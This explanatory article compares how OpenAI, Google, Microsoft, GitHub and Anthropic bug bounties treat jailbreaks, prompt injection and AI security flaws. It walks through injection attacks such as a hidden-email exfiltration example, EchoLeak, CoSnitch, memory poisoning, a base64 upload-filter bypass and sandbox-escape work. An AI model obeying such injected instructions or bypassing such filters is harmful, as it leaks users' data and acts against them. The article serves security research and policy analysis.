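# Security vulnerabilities and model behavior in AI companies' bug bounty rules

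## What a bug bounty's scope decides

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers who find flaws in its products and report them privately. Large software companies have made such offers for well over a decade. Google started in 2010. In 2025 it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. In 2023 several companies began to write bounty rules for AI products. They had to decide whether it counts as a bug when a language model produces false, offensive or dangerous text while every password check and access control around it works properly. Ordinary software seldom raises this question.

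The companies settle this in the *scope* of the bounty, the written rules on which products and kinds of flaw they will accept and pay for. Most companies separate security vulnerabilities from model behavior. A *security vulnerability* is a flaw that lets people get data, gain access or take actions they have no right to, or deny these to others. OpenAI (2025) defines it in the security field's traditional terms, as a flaw that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. *Model behavior* is what a model outputs or does in response to input, considered apart from any breach of access. A report describes a *content issue* if the only harm is in the content of the output.

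### Where a report can go

A bug bounty is the only channel that routinely offers money to someone who finds a flaw. A *vulnerability disclosure program* accepts security reports and protects researchers who act in good faith, but doesn't promise payment. A feedback form collects examples of bad output for the people who train the model.

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on April 11, 2023, and hired Bugcrowd, which runs such programs for other companies, to manage submissions and payments (OpenAI, 2023). Its 2025 policy covers outside security reports more generally. Under that policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, investigates it, and credits the finder on request, but it may pay a reward only for reports submitted through the bounty. Complaints about what ChatGPT writes go to a separate form for model behavior. Google's equivalent is the feedback button inside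 the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior.

### What a researcher gains from being in scope

The first benefit of being in scope is payment, though being in scope does not guarantee it. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, pays nothing for low-severity flaws, even real ones. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once when several flaws share a cause. It may also award $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

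*Safe harbor* is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. This matters because testing someone else's systems can look exactly like breaking into them. The promise has conditions. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it withholds protection from anyone who makes threats. In its July 2024 security rules, OpenAI told researchers to use only their own accounts and, if they came across other people's data, to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

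A company can offer safe harbor for research it doesn't pay for. In those rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks and similar findings but extended safe harbor to people who researched them within the policy. Anthropic directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address and does not specify whether its safe harbor, which covers research into "vulnerabilities", also applies to jailbreaks reported there.

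Staff also *triage* each report that is in scope, which means they reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and decide who should deal with it. OpenAI started from Bugcrowd's standard rating scale and promised a detailed explanation to any researcher whose finding it downgraded. It also promised to fix confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner", while Anthropic promises to take prompt steps to fix them as far as feasible.

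In return, researchers keep their findings private for a time. Anthropic asks them not to disclose anything until it gives written confirmation, while OpenAI aimed to authorize publication within 90 days of a report. Google pays a reward only if the researcher allows time for a fix, though it says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence".

A researcher whose report falls outside the scope is not guaranteed any of this, but may still get some of it. Microsoft reviews such reports case by case, may pay under a more general award policy, and may credit the researcher publicly if the report leads to a fix.

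Scope also depends on the product, so a flaw that is a valid report at one company can be a misdirected one at another. Microsoft's Copilot program covers the assistant on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in its phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, but Microsoft wants flaws in the underlying OpenAI model reported to OpenAI. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, runs a separate bounty for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. But it refers flaws in the Copilot chat extension for one popular code editor to Microsoft, which maintains that extension.

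### The terms for AI flaws

A developer who builds a product on a language model gives the model standing instructions about what to do and what to refuse. These instructions, called the *system prompt*, are normally hidden from the user. The user's messages and any documents the model reads on the user's behalf come after the system prompt. The model receives all of this as text and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only work on, which is where most of the disputed findings in bounty programs originate.

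A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce output that its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. In a *direct prompt injection*, the user types instructions that override those of the application's developer, for example to get free essays from an airline's booking assistant. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and a victim's AI system reads and follows them.

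Hidden instructions are more dangerous in systems that can do more. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by sending email, running code or browsing. A chatbot that obeys a hidden instruction may print something odd, but an agent may send a person's or company's data to someone not entitled to it, which is called *data exfiltration*. Security engineers describe this as crossing a *trust boundary*, the line between parties or components with different permissions. Trust boundaries separate one user's account from another's, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) from the computer that hosts it.

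A *hallucination* is model output that presents something false or nonexistent as real. Hallucinations matter to bounty staff because they can look like proof of a break-in. A model asked for a secret key may make one up, and a model asked to act as a computer may print convincing results of commands that never ran. OpenAI's July 2024 rules excluded both kinds of output. Anyone who believed they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of a command that identifies the machine. GitHub pays nothing for strings suggested by Copilot that only look like access tokens.

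### One email assistant, two reports

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that reads a user's inbox, drafts replies, and can attach and send files. The developer has told it never to write threats. A user, Ana, asks for a threatening letter, and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a scene in a novel where a character reads such a letter aloud, and the assistant writes it. Ana has found a jailbreak, which gave her text that the developer did not want her to have. But she asked for the text herself and it appeared on her own screen. No one's files have been sent anywhere, and she has gained no new access.

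The next morning a stranger emails her. Below an ordinary greeting, the email contains instructions in white text on a white background for any AI system that reads it to collect the user's files and send them to an outside address. When Ana asks the assistant to summarize her new mail, it follows the hidden instructions and sends her files. This is an indirect prompt injection that ends in data exfiltration. The stranger had no permission to open Ana's files, but got them through an assistant that could use hers.

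In both incidents, text led the model to do something its developer had forbidden or never intended, so whether the model misbehaved does not distinguish them. Bounty rules mostly determine scope by what happened as a result and who was affected.

Google drew this distinction in its first criteria for AI bugs, which excluded jailbreaks and false statements that users produce in their own sessions (Google, 2023). It accepted prompt injections that a victim cannot see and that change the state of the victim's account or assets. Google launched a dedicated AI program in October 2025, and one of its examples of a qualifying bug is even closer to Ana's second morning. In that example, an injected prompt summarizes all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker (quoted in Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*).

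Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope under the 2025 rules, but lists data exfiltration and "rogue actions" as qualifying. This probably means that Google pays nothing for an injection by itself, but does pay for the theft or unauthorized act it leads to.

Other companies' rules have much the same result. Microsoft rejects prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, which excludes Ana's letter but leaves the stolen files eligible. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty, reasoning that they are not discrete bugs with direct fixes. It then opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). That program covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks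 a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. If the stranger's email worked only once in ten tries, the report would fall below that threshold, even though Ana's files would still have been stolen.

GitHub's rules for Copilot also require a concrete effect, such as exposure of another customer's data or an action taken without the confirmation it normally requires. GitHub does not pay for a report that shows only that untrusted text can steer the assistant. Suppose the email assistant had shown Ana the outgoing message, with her files attached, and she had clicked "send" without looking closely. Under the reasoning GitHub applies to code changes that a user reviews and accepts, the result would follow from her decision, and the report would be ineligible.

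Anthropic's rules settle only the first of Ana's reports. They limit the bounty to vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code and explicitly exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, so the threatening letter does not qualify. They do not mention prompt injection, so the outcome of her report on the stolen files would depend on whether Anthropic's reviewers saw a flaw in the software around the model or an issue with the model's responses.

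Some findings fall between the two incidents. If Ana persuaded the assistant to print its system prompt, she would obtain something the developer meant to hide, but no other user would lose anything. Microsoft pays nothing for this, and Google's 2023 criteria allowed a reward only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

### The programs and their dates

OpenAI has two public programs. SecurityWeek reports that the newer one also runs on Bugcrowd and follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions. The other companies in the table each have one main program relevant to AI products.

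| Company | Program | Launched | Host | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug Bounty Program (security) | April 11, 2023 | Bugcrowd | July 2024 |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | March 25, 2026 | Bugcrowd | March 2026 |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 6, 2025; first AI criteria October 26, 2023 | Google's Bug Hunters site | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Copilot Bounty Program | October 12, 2023 | Microsoft's researcher portal | April 7, 2026 |
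| GitHub | GitHub Bug Bounty, Copilot rules | 2014; Copilot rules undated | GitHub's own site | In force November 2026 |
| Meta | Meta Bug Bounty | 2011, as Facebook | Meta's own site | Taken up with training-data extraction |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty program | Not stated in its rules | HackerOne | May 7, 2026 |

Microsoft publishes a running list of revisions to its bounty program, and several of them changed which flaws qualify. In November 2024 it removed the list of eligible flaws from the program page and referred researchers to a separate document that classifies the severity of AI vulnerabilities, so the page alone does not give all the criteria. In February 2025 it began to accept flaws of moderate severity. In September 2025 it dropped "model manipulation" as an award category to match the severity document.

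According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI's latest revision raises rewards for security flaws of medium severity and above and offers extra payments for well-documented reports and for tests of newly launched features.

Elsewhere, companies changed their bounty rules in 2026 because of the number of reports people now produce with AI. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, says GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of these reports. In October, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which is separate from its AI program. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of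 which Google said were invalid. Anthropic's May 2026 rules require a working demonstration with every report and let its staff close theoretical findings written by AI.

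## Four rejected Copilot reports and Microsoft's test of harm to another user

In early 2026, John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published a post about four problems he had found in Microsoft Copilot and reported to the company. Microsoft had closed his cases and, according to the security blog HackingPassion, told him that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Microsoft does not seem to have denied that his techniques worked. The dispute was over whether they counted as a vulnerability.

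Russell made Copilot reveal its system prompt through direct and indirect prompt injection. He also got a forbidden file type past Copilot's upload filter and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code. Both HackingPassion and TecnetOne, a technology company that wrote up the dispute, mention four problems but list only three. They probably count the two kinds of injection as separate reports.

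### What the two sides argued

The upload filter drew the most attention. Copilot refuses certain file types for security reasons. Russell encoded a refused file in base64, which represents any file as ordinary letters and digits, and uploaded the result as plain text. He could then reconstruct the file inside the session and have Copilot analyze it. He considered this a security flaw because it bypassed a security restriction.

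Some experts answered that findings like Russell's occur because all language models have trouble telling instructions from data, a problem developers can hardly fix without making the product less useful. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs that Copilot accepted. He therefore blamed Microsoft's input checks rather than language models generally.

Claude's refusal of some inputs is a fair answer to anyone who calls the problem unavoidable, although it doesn't show that Claude would refuse reworded ones. It doesn't answer Microsoft, whose argument didn't depend on whether the inputs could be blocked. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft judged the findings against its published criteria and concluded that they crossed no defined security boundary, because their effects stayed within the user's own session and nobody gained unauthorized data or extra privileges. Microsoft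 has accepted other Copilot flaws as vulnerabilities even though they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data.

### The bug bar for prompt injection

Microsoft's criteria are in a severity scale that it calls a *bug bar*. In the part that covers AI, Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". Strange or forbidden output is therefore not enough by itself. The rating depends on what the attacker can do and how much the victim has to do first:

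- **Critical:** the attacker can exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user.
- **Important:** the attacker can do the same things, but only after some interaction, such as a click.
- **No severity listed:** the attacker can only influence or manipulate the generated output.

Microsoft uses the same scale for *input perturbation*, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, to make the model give a wrong output. This suggests that an attack's consequences matter more to Microsoft than its technique. The emphasis on exfiltration also matches the AI vulnerability reports Microsoft receives, in which it describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most widely used techniques and data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated results (Microsoft, 2025).

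An attack called EchoLeak fits the description of a Critical flaw. As Adir Gruss, a cofounder of the security company Aim Security, explained to Fortune (2025), the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads it while scanning the user's mail in the background, searches internal files for sensitive data, and hides where the instructions came from. The user doesn't have to click on anything. Researchers are still finding attacks of this kind. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered three similar methods, under the name ReLeak, on December 5.

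Microsoft treats the bug bar as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Even a highly rated flaw may earn no reward, because under its Copilot bounty Microsoft typically pays nothing for a category of flaw if it is already investigating a broad mitigation for it.

### Two questions, applied to Russell's reports

Microsoft doesn't phrase it this way, but its ratings depend on who the victim is and which trust boundary the attacker crossed. To qualify, a finding must harm someone other than the attacker and get the attacker past a boundary meant to keep them out. The victim is usually another user but can be Microsoft, which rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical.

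Microsoft rates a flaw Important if a crafted input makes a model reveal part of another user's confidential prompt. It does not consider it a vulnerability when a similar input makes the model reveal Microsoft's own system prompt, a leak that doesn't expose another user's words.

Russell reported a direct injection that reveals Copilot's system prompt. The finding fails on both questions. Russell was the only user in the session, so no other user lost anything. Microsoft lost some secrecy, but it has decided that its security rules don't protect the system prompt.

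Indirect injection that reveals the system prompt can involve a second person. But if Copilot shows its system prompt only to the person using it, the attacker who hid the instructions receives nothing. The finding would qualify if the same hidden text made Copilot send that person's files to the attacker. TecnetOne mentions a comparable case in which invisible text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That would annoy whoever opened the document but would not give the attacker any of their data.

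Russell's report on bypassing the upload filter is the hardest of the four to classify. He did defeat a security control, but the file was his own and he rebuilt it in his own session. Whether the filter counts as a trust boundary depends on what it protects. If Microsoft blocks a file type because such files could be used to attack a server that many customers share, a researcher could demonstrate an attack on that server, but Russell showed only that the file could get past the filter.

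Running code inside a sandbox does not cross its boundary, because the sandbox exists to run code. In 2025, before Russell ran his commands, the security company Eye Security ran many commands in Copilot's sandbox and downloaded files from it. Microsoft's bounty excludes cases where a model only pretends to run code, but that exclusion does not apply to commands that really run. To cross the boundary, Russell would have had to reach the host computer, another customer's session, or data that his own account could not open.

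Microsoft's decisions therefore follow from its rules, though there is some doubt about the upload filter. This does not show whether the rules exclude the right reports.

### CoSnitch, a flaw that did cross a boundary

In August 2026 Microsoft disclosed a Copilot flaw that clearly involved a victim and a security boundary. The security company Varonis found the flaw in the consumer version of Copilot and describes the attack in *CoSnitch* (2026). A victim clicks a link to Copilot's real website. The link contains a prompt written by the attacker, which Copilot immediately runs in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed it.

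The prompt can tell Copilot to search the services the victim has connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. It then tells Copilot to open a web address with the findings encoded in it, which sends them to the attacker's server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that without connected apps, the researchers could take only what the victim had shared in Copilot sessions.

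Gmail and the permission that let Copilot read it both worked properly. The victim had granted that permission for their own requests, but the attacker found a way to use it, which crosses the boundary between a stranger and the victim's account. The attack also shows why who wrote a prompt matters more than where it appears. CoSnitch's malicious text looks like a direct injection because it arrives as the user's own message, but someone else wrote it.

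Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-24301 in a public catalogue that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. In its advisory, Microsoft rates CoSnitch Critical, with a score of 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual severity scale. Microsoft also notes there that the attack requires the user to do something, which would make it Important under the bug bar, but doesn't explain the higher rating. It may have chosen that rating because the attack was easy, since it lists the complexity as low and says the attacker needed no existing privileges.

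SearchLeak, another 2026 finding by Varonis, is also an exception. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft classed it as Critical too, and Varonis says it also took one click. Microsoft seems to apply the distinction between Critical and Important more loosely than the bug bar suggests.

Varonis says it told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025 and that patches arrived on August 18, 2026. But Techzine dates the report to November and says Microsoft took its first measures in February, when it stopped links from inserting text directly into Copilot's input field. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

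### How Microsoft's rules changed

Microsoft has considered who is harmed from the beginning, but in 2023 it was less strict about the boundary. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, published that August, introduced Microsoft's first bug bar for AI. It covered manipulation of a model's responses, manipulation of its training, and attempts to infer protected information from it. If a manipulated response appeared only to the attacker, the finding was out of scope, and Microsoft asked researchers to send it through the product's feedback channel.

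Microsoft assigned a higher severity when another user saw the manipulated response, or when someone used it to make a decision affecting another user, even if the attacker didn't steal data or take any action in the victim's account. The current bug bar rates prompt injection Critical or Important only if the attacker does one of those things. It lists no severity for an attack that only changes an answer someone else reads.

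Microsoft also narrowed its definition of an injection. In 2023 it said that adding irrelevant text to a prompt was not a vulnerability, but that a command causing the model to perform a completely different task was. Under the present definition, such a command qualifies only if the task has a specific security impact. This is easier to apply consistently, because staff can check whether data left an account more easily than they can judge how far a model strayed from its purpose, but it leaves some attacks on other users without a clear place in the scale.

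In October 2023 Microsoft opened the forerunner of its current Copilot program, a bounty for AI-powered Bing search. In 2025 it expanded the program from three types of vulnerability to 14. In February of that year, Microsoft (2025) added its bug bar for online services as a second standard for Copilot reports. Microsoft uses the bug bar to rate common flaws in online services and web applications by the kind of data they expose. The addition therefore mainly helped people who found conventional software flaws in Copilot and did little for someone like Russell, whose findings affected only his own session.

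### When a system prompt counts as a secret

Microsoft reversed its position on system prompts. The August 2023 bug bar listed *prompt extraction* as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Two months later, the Bing bounty included revealing Bing's prompts among its examples of eligible findings. A researcher who did to Bing then what Russell later did to Copilot could have cited that example. The current bug bar excludes these findings, however the researcher obtains the prompt.

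Google's 2023 condition, that the prompt must contain sensitive information, is close to Microsoft's original approach, though it is a threshold rather than a sliding scale. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a similar view. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP does not consider a revealed system prompt inherently a vulnerability, but sees a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data, if the developer relies on it to enforce security, or if knowing it helps an attacker bypass controls or gain privileges. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a model's rules just by using it and watching its responses.

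If a developer has put a database password in the system prompt, Google's rule would count disclosure of the prompt as a vulnerability. Microsoft's present wording still would not, so the researcher would probably have to report the exposed password as a separate flaw and show what it gives access to. Neither company would count the disclosure of a prompt that contains only instructions about tone and forbidden topics.

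Microsoft's wording is simpler, and it gives developers a good reason not to keep secrets in a prompt. But it drops a distinction that Microsoft made in its 2023 rule. Google's version seems better on this point because it makes eligibility depend on what the disclosure exposed, while still excluding most leaked prompts.

### When the user is the one harmed

The two-question test works well when an attacker steals something, but less well when the attacker changes what the victim sees or believes. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes an attack that hides instructions in a Word document. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, follows them and quietly alters figures in a report the user is preparing. It also copies the instructions into the finished file, which can then affect the next document. Microsoft released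 two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

The attack clearly has a victim, since someone may send out a report with false numbers in it, but the boundary is harder to identify. The attacker receives no data, and Copilot already has permission to edit the document. The classification depends on whether changing a user's report counts as a "privileged action" on that user's behalf, and Microsoft's bug bar does not define that term. If it does count, the flaw is at least Important; otherwise, the attack only influences output and has no listed severity. This case would be easier to classify under Google's 2023 criteria, which cover hidden injections that change the state of the victim's account or assets.

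A less noticeable form of manipulation targets an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one gives the assistant instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It warned that the resulting bias could affect advice on health, finance and security without the user knowing.

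Microsoft clearly regards this as a security problem and has deployed protections in Copilot. Still, its bug bar has no obvious rating for an attack whose only result is biased advice. One of the three vulnerabilities Varonis counted in CoSnitch is a similar attack on Copilot's memory, carried out through a web page that the victim asks Copilot to summarize. But Microsoft's advisory classifies all of CoSnitch as an information disclosure, so it's unclear how Microsoft would have rated the memory attack by itself.

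Microsoft also decides where the security boundary lies. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an injection hidden in a file's name that affects GitHub's coding assistant. Tenable, a security company, first contacted GitHub, then reported the finding to Microsoft, as the project's security instructions directed. Microsoft replied that this was not a security issue because it should be prevented by Workspace Trust, a code editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before enabling riskier functions. On this reasoning, the boundary is the user's decision to trust the folder, and anything that follows is the user's responsibility. That is reasonable if users understand what they are agreeing to, but less convincing if they have to click "trust" just to get their work done.

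### When a harmless flaw is part of an attack

A finding can also fail the test by itself and later become one step in a serious attack. CPO Magazine describes SearchLeak as three vulnerabilities that were of little concern separately. Combined, they let an attacker steal data, and Microsoft gave the chain a single CVE number and a Critical rating. If three researchers had each reported one of the vulnerabilities, Microsoft might have rated each one much lower or not at all.

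CoSnitch began when Varonis' researchers asked Copilot how to make a prompt run without the user's involvement. Copilot answered that this was impossible and explained why. They kept asking about its explanations until it mentioned an undocumented setting for links to Copilot and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting and it worked. Like a leaked system prompt, Copilot's description of its own workings revealed internal details to the person asking and harmed nobody at that point, but it gave Varonis the first part of an attack that Microsoft rated Critical.

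Work on Copilot's sandbox raises the same concern about Russell's command execution. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026), a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker gains a live channel into the user's chat and can send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav also shows how the document can lead to an escape from the sandbox. This shows that activity inside the sandbox can matter to someone looking for a way out, but it doesn't make what Russell reported a vulnerability, since he did not demonstrate an escape.

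Microsoft has a good reason to judge a report by what the researcher demonstrates. Almost any fact about a system could help some future attacker, and a program that paid for every such fact would attract many speculative reports. But the rule also gives researchers a reason to withhold a small flaw until they find the others needed for a complete attack, because the small flaw alone probably won't earn a reward. Meanwhile the flaw stays unfixed, and an attacker may find it.

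## OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks and its 2026 safety bounty

Microsoft rejected Russell's findings because they harmed only Russell. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it said it wouldn't pay for jailbreaks because it couldn't fix them one at a time. Google later gave several more reasons for excluding jailbreaks, some of which would also rule out indirect prompt injection. OpenAI and Google both pay for indirect prompt injection when it does enough harm.

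### What the 2023 rules excluded

The bounty covered ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, and some of the company's accounts with outside services. The rules at launch, as quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, excluded anything about the content of prompts and responses unless it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service.

The July 2024 rules contain the same sentence, followed by examples. OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks such as DAN, a family of prompts that tell ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual restrictions. It also would not pay for hallucinations, or for getting a model to "say bad things to you", explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code.

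The exception for security impact is hard to apply when the model's output is the only evidence. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) is a researcher's account of such a case. During ordinary use, ChatGPT gave Uzonyi detailed medical information unrelated to the conversation. A reviewer closed Uzonyi's report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. After further reports, OpenAI reopened the case and said an internal review had confirmed an underlying technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The report received the top priority rating and $2,000.

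Uzonyi's abstract describes the data as confirmed to belong to another user, but according to the same account, OpenAI did not confirm that the information was authentic or that it belonged to anyone else. OpenAI evidently found a real flaw, though it is unclear whether a real patient's records leaked. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to internal logs check such a report before anyone closes it. That seems right. An outsider usually cannot tell a stranger's record from an invented one, so only the company can verify the impact its rules require.

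### The fixability argument

OpenAI's stated reason for the exclusion is that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It gave this reason in 2023 and repeated it in the 2024 rules. OpenAI states the argument briefly. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A bounty pays for reports that let the company remove a flaw. OpenAI's rules promise credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration.
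2. An ordinary vulnerability has a location. If a server fails to check who owns a file, an engineer can add the check, which then stops every request that relied on its absence.
3. A jailbreak usually has no such location. Training makes a model likely to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input for which that training failed. If the company blocks the exact wording, other wordings may still work.
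4. A lasting remedy has to change the model's response to a wide range of inputs. OpenAI says this often takes "substantial research and a broader approach".
5. A single jailbreak report is therefore useful as an example for the people who improve the model, but it doesn't lead to a fix of its own. OpenAI wants those people to receive it through a feedback form instead.

The third step is true of most jailbreaks but not all. Suppose a company applies a safety filter to typed requests but forgets to apply it to spoken ones. A researcher who gets forbidden answers by speaking has found a jailbreak that an engineer can fix in one place.

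The first step is more doubtful, because a company can pay for useful information even when no immediate fix follows. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI could reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases". It also pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns, which researchers have to apply to join.

Google's public bounty program for abuse risks covered its AI products before October 2025. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google contrasts these risks with security vulnerabilities, "where an identified loophole requires a fix". One of its examples is a social app that lets people check which of their contacts have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge database of users.

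Google paid up to $13,337 for such findings. This only partly answers OpenAI, since a limit on lookups is still a specific change that an engineer can make. Still, it shows that a bounty can reward someone for finding a risk that the company will reduce but never fully remove.

### Google's reasons

Google had also excluded jailbreaks, and it explained why in a December 2024 review of its first year of AI rewards. Google wrote that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. It added that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that preventing all of them may be "completely infeasible".

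Another of Google's reasons concerns payment. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, so its staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one. If one researcher gets a forbidden answer by asking for a scene in a novel, and another gets a different forbidden answer by asking for a film script in French, they may have found one weakness or two. Google said it was hard to write specific rules for deciding this.

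Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers had consistently asked it to include them. It planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded findings, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates. Grants pay for the work rather than for reporting a finding first, so they avoid much of the problem with duplicates.

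Ten months later Google launched its dedicated AI program and kept the exclusion. Kotsovinos and Flynn said that content problems call for "long-term, model-wide safety training", which is close to OpenAI's argument. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward program isn't "the right format" for these problems, because the program's main goal is to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them promptly. Retraining a model is slow and draws on many examples, so it would be hard to tie a quick reward to any one of them.

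### Which reasons also apply to indirect prompt injection

Between them, OpenAI and Google claim that jailbreaks have no single or complete fix and that there is no fair way to pay for them. Google also bases its argument on who is affected. Indirect prompt injection is a useful test of these claims because it exploits a similar weakness in the model, yet companies accept reports of it.

Excluding problems because they have no single fix would rule out some indirect injections but not others. Attackers can get past a block by rewording a hidden instruction as easily as by rewording a jailbreak. But an attacker using a hidden instruction also needs a way to put it in front of the victim's assistant, and usually a way to get data out. Engineers can often close those routes in ordinary software.

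Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a 2025 vulnerability that let a link carry an attacker's prompt into ChatGPT when someone clicked it. The later CoSnitch attack on Copilot worked in much the same way. OpenAI tightened its handling of web addresses and added protection against automatic submission, using information the browser sends about where a request came from. These changes closed this route, but the model could still be susceptible to malicious prompts. Tenable reported the problem on April 15, and the fix had reached all users by April 30.

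Google's figures also suggest that AI findings aren't unusually hard to act on. By December 2024 it had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate the problem. Google said the rate was similar for its bounties overall.

If a company could pay bounties only for problems it expected to eliminate, it couldn't pay for indirect prompt injection. OpenAI calls defending against prompt injection a challenge across the AI industry and expects attackers to keep developing new methods. Most ordinary bounties would also be hard to justify, since nobody expects to find every bug in a web browser.

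To pay fairly for injections, staff can group reports by the route the attack takes and the harm it does. Grouping helps because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction endlessly, so injections also produce near-duplicates. For example, ten emails that steal files through the same flaw in how an assistant loads images can count as one bug. Google's abuse rules already allowed its reward panel to pay once for several closely related reports.

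Jailbreaks are harder to group in this way because they usually involve typing into the chat box to get forbidden text. But a company can reduce this practical difficulty by defining in advance what counts as success, as the invited jailbreak bounties do.

Only one of Google's reasons, that the harm is limited to the user's own session, clearly separates jailbreaks from indirect injection. It applies to most jailbreaks but not to indirect injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people. Microsoft uses essentially the same test. Fixability seems to be a better explanation of where OpenAI wants reports sent than of which findings deserve money.

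The argument about sessions is weaker when a model's answer could harm someone other than the user. If a model gives someone working instructions for a poison, the person at risk may never have used the product. Google's abuse rules partly addressed this problem by excluding harmful uses that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is available online. The problem remains for dangerous answers that people can't easily find elsewhere.

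### What the Safety Bug Bounty accepts

The program OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers design and implementation issues that could lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google's abuse rules used nearly the same wording, with "significant" instead of "material".

#### Third-party prompt injection

OpenAI names its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples of products that an attacker's text might hijack, the way the stranger's email hijacked Ana's assistant. The clause covers harmful actions as well as leaks, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

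This threshold addresses a problem Google described in 2024. When staff try a reported prompt and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. If an attack works half the time and each try is independent, five tries give staff about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. For an attack that works 1% of the time, they would need about 69 tries for a 50% chance.

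However, the threshold is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who sends an attack with a 1% success rate to 10,000 people whose agents all read it can expect about 100 successes. OpenAI's rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some attacks that would be worth an attacker's time.

The security bounty might already have paid for some of these attacks, because stolen data is a verifiable security impact. The new program covers them by name, so researchers no longer have to argue that a text-based attack is more than a content issue.

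#### Harmful actions by agents

OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website "at scale". A separate clause covers other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report indicates "plausible and material harm". Neither clause requires an outside attacker. The two clauses are a larger change than the one on prompt injection because an agent can do harm using only the access its user gave it.

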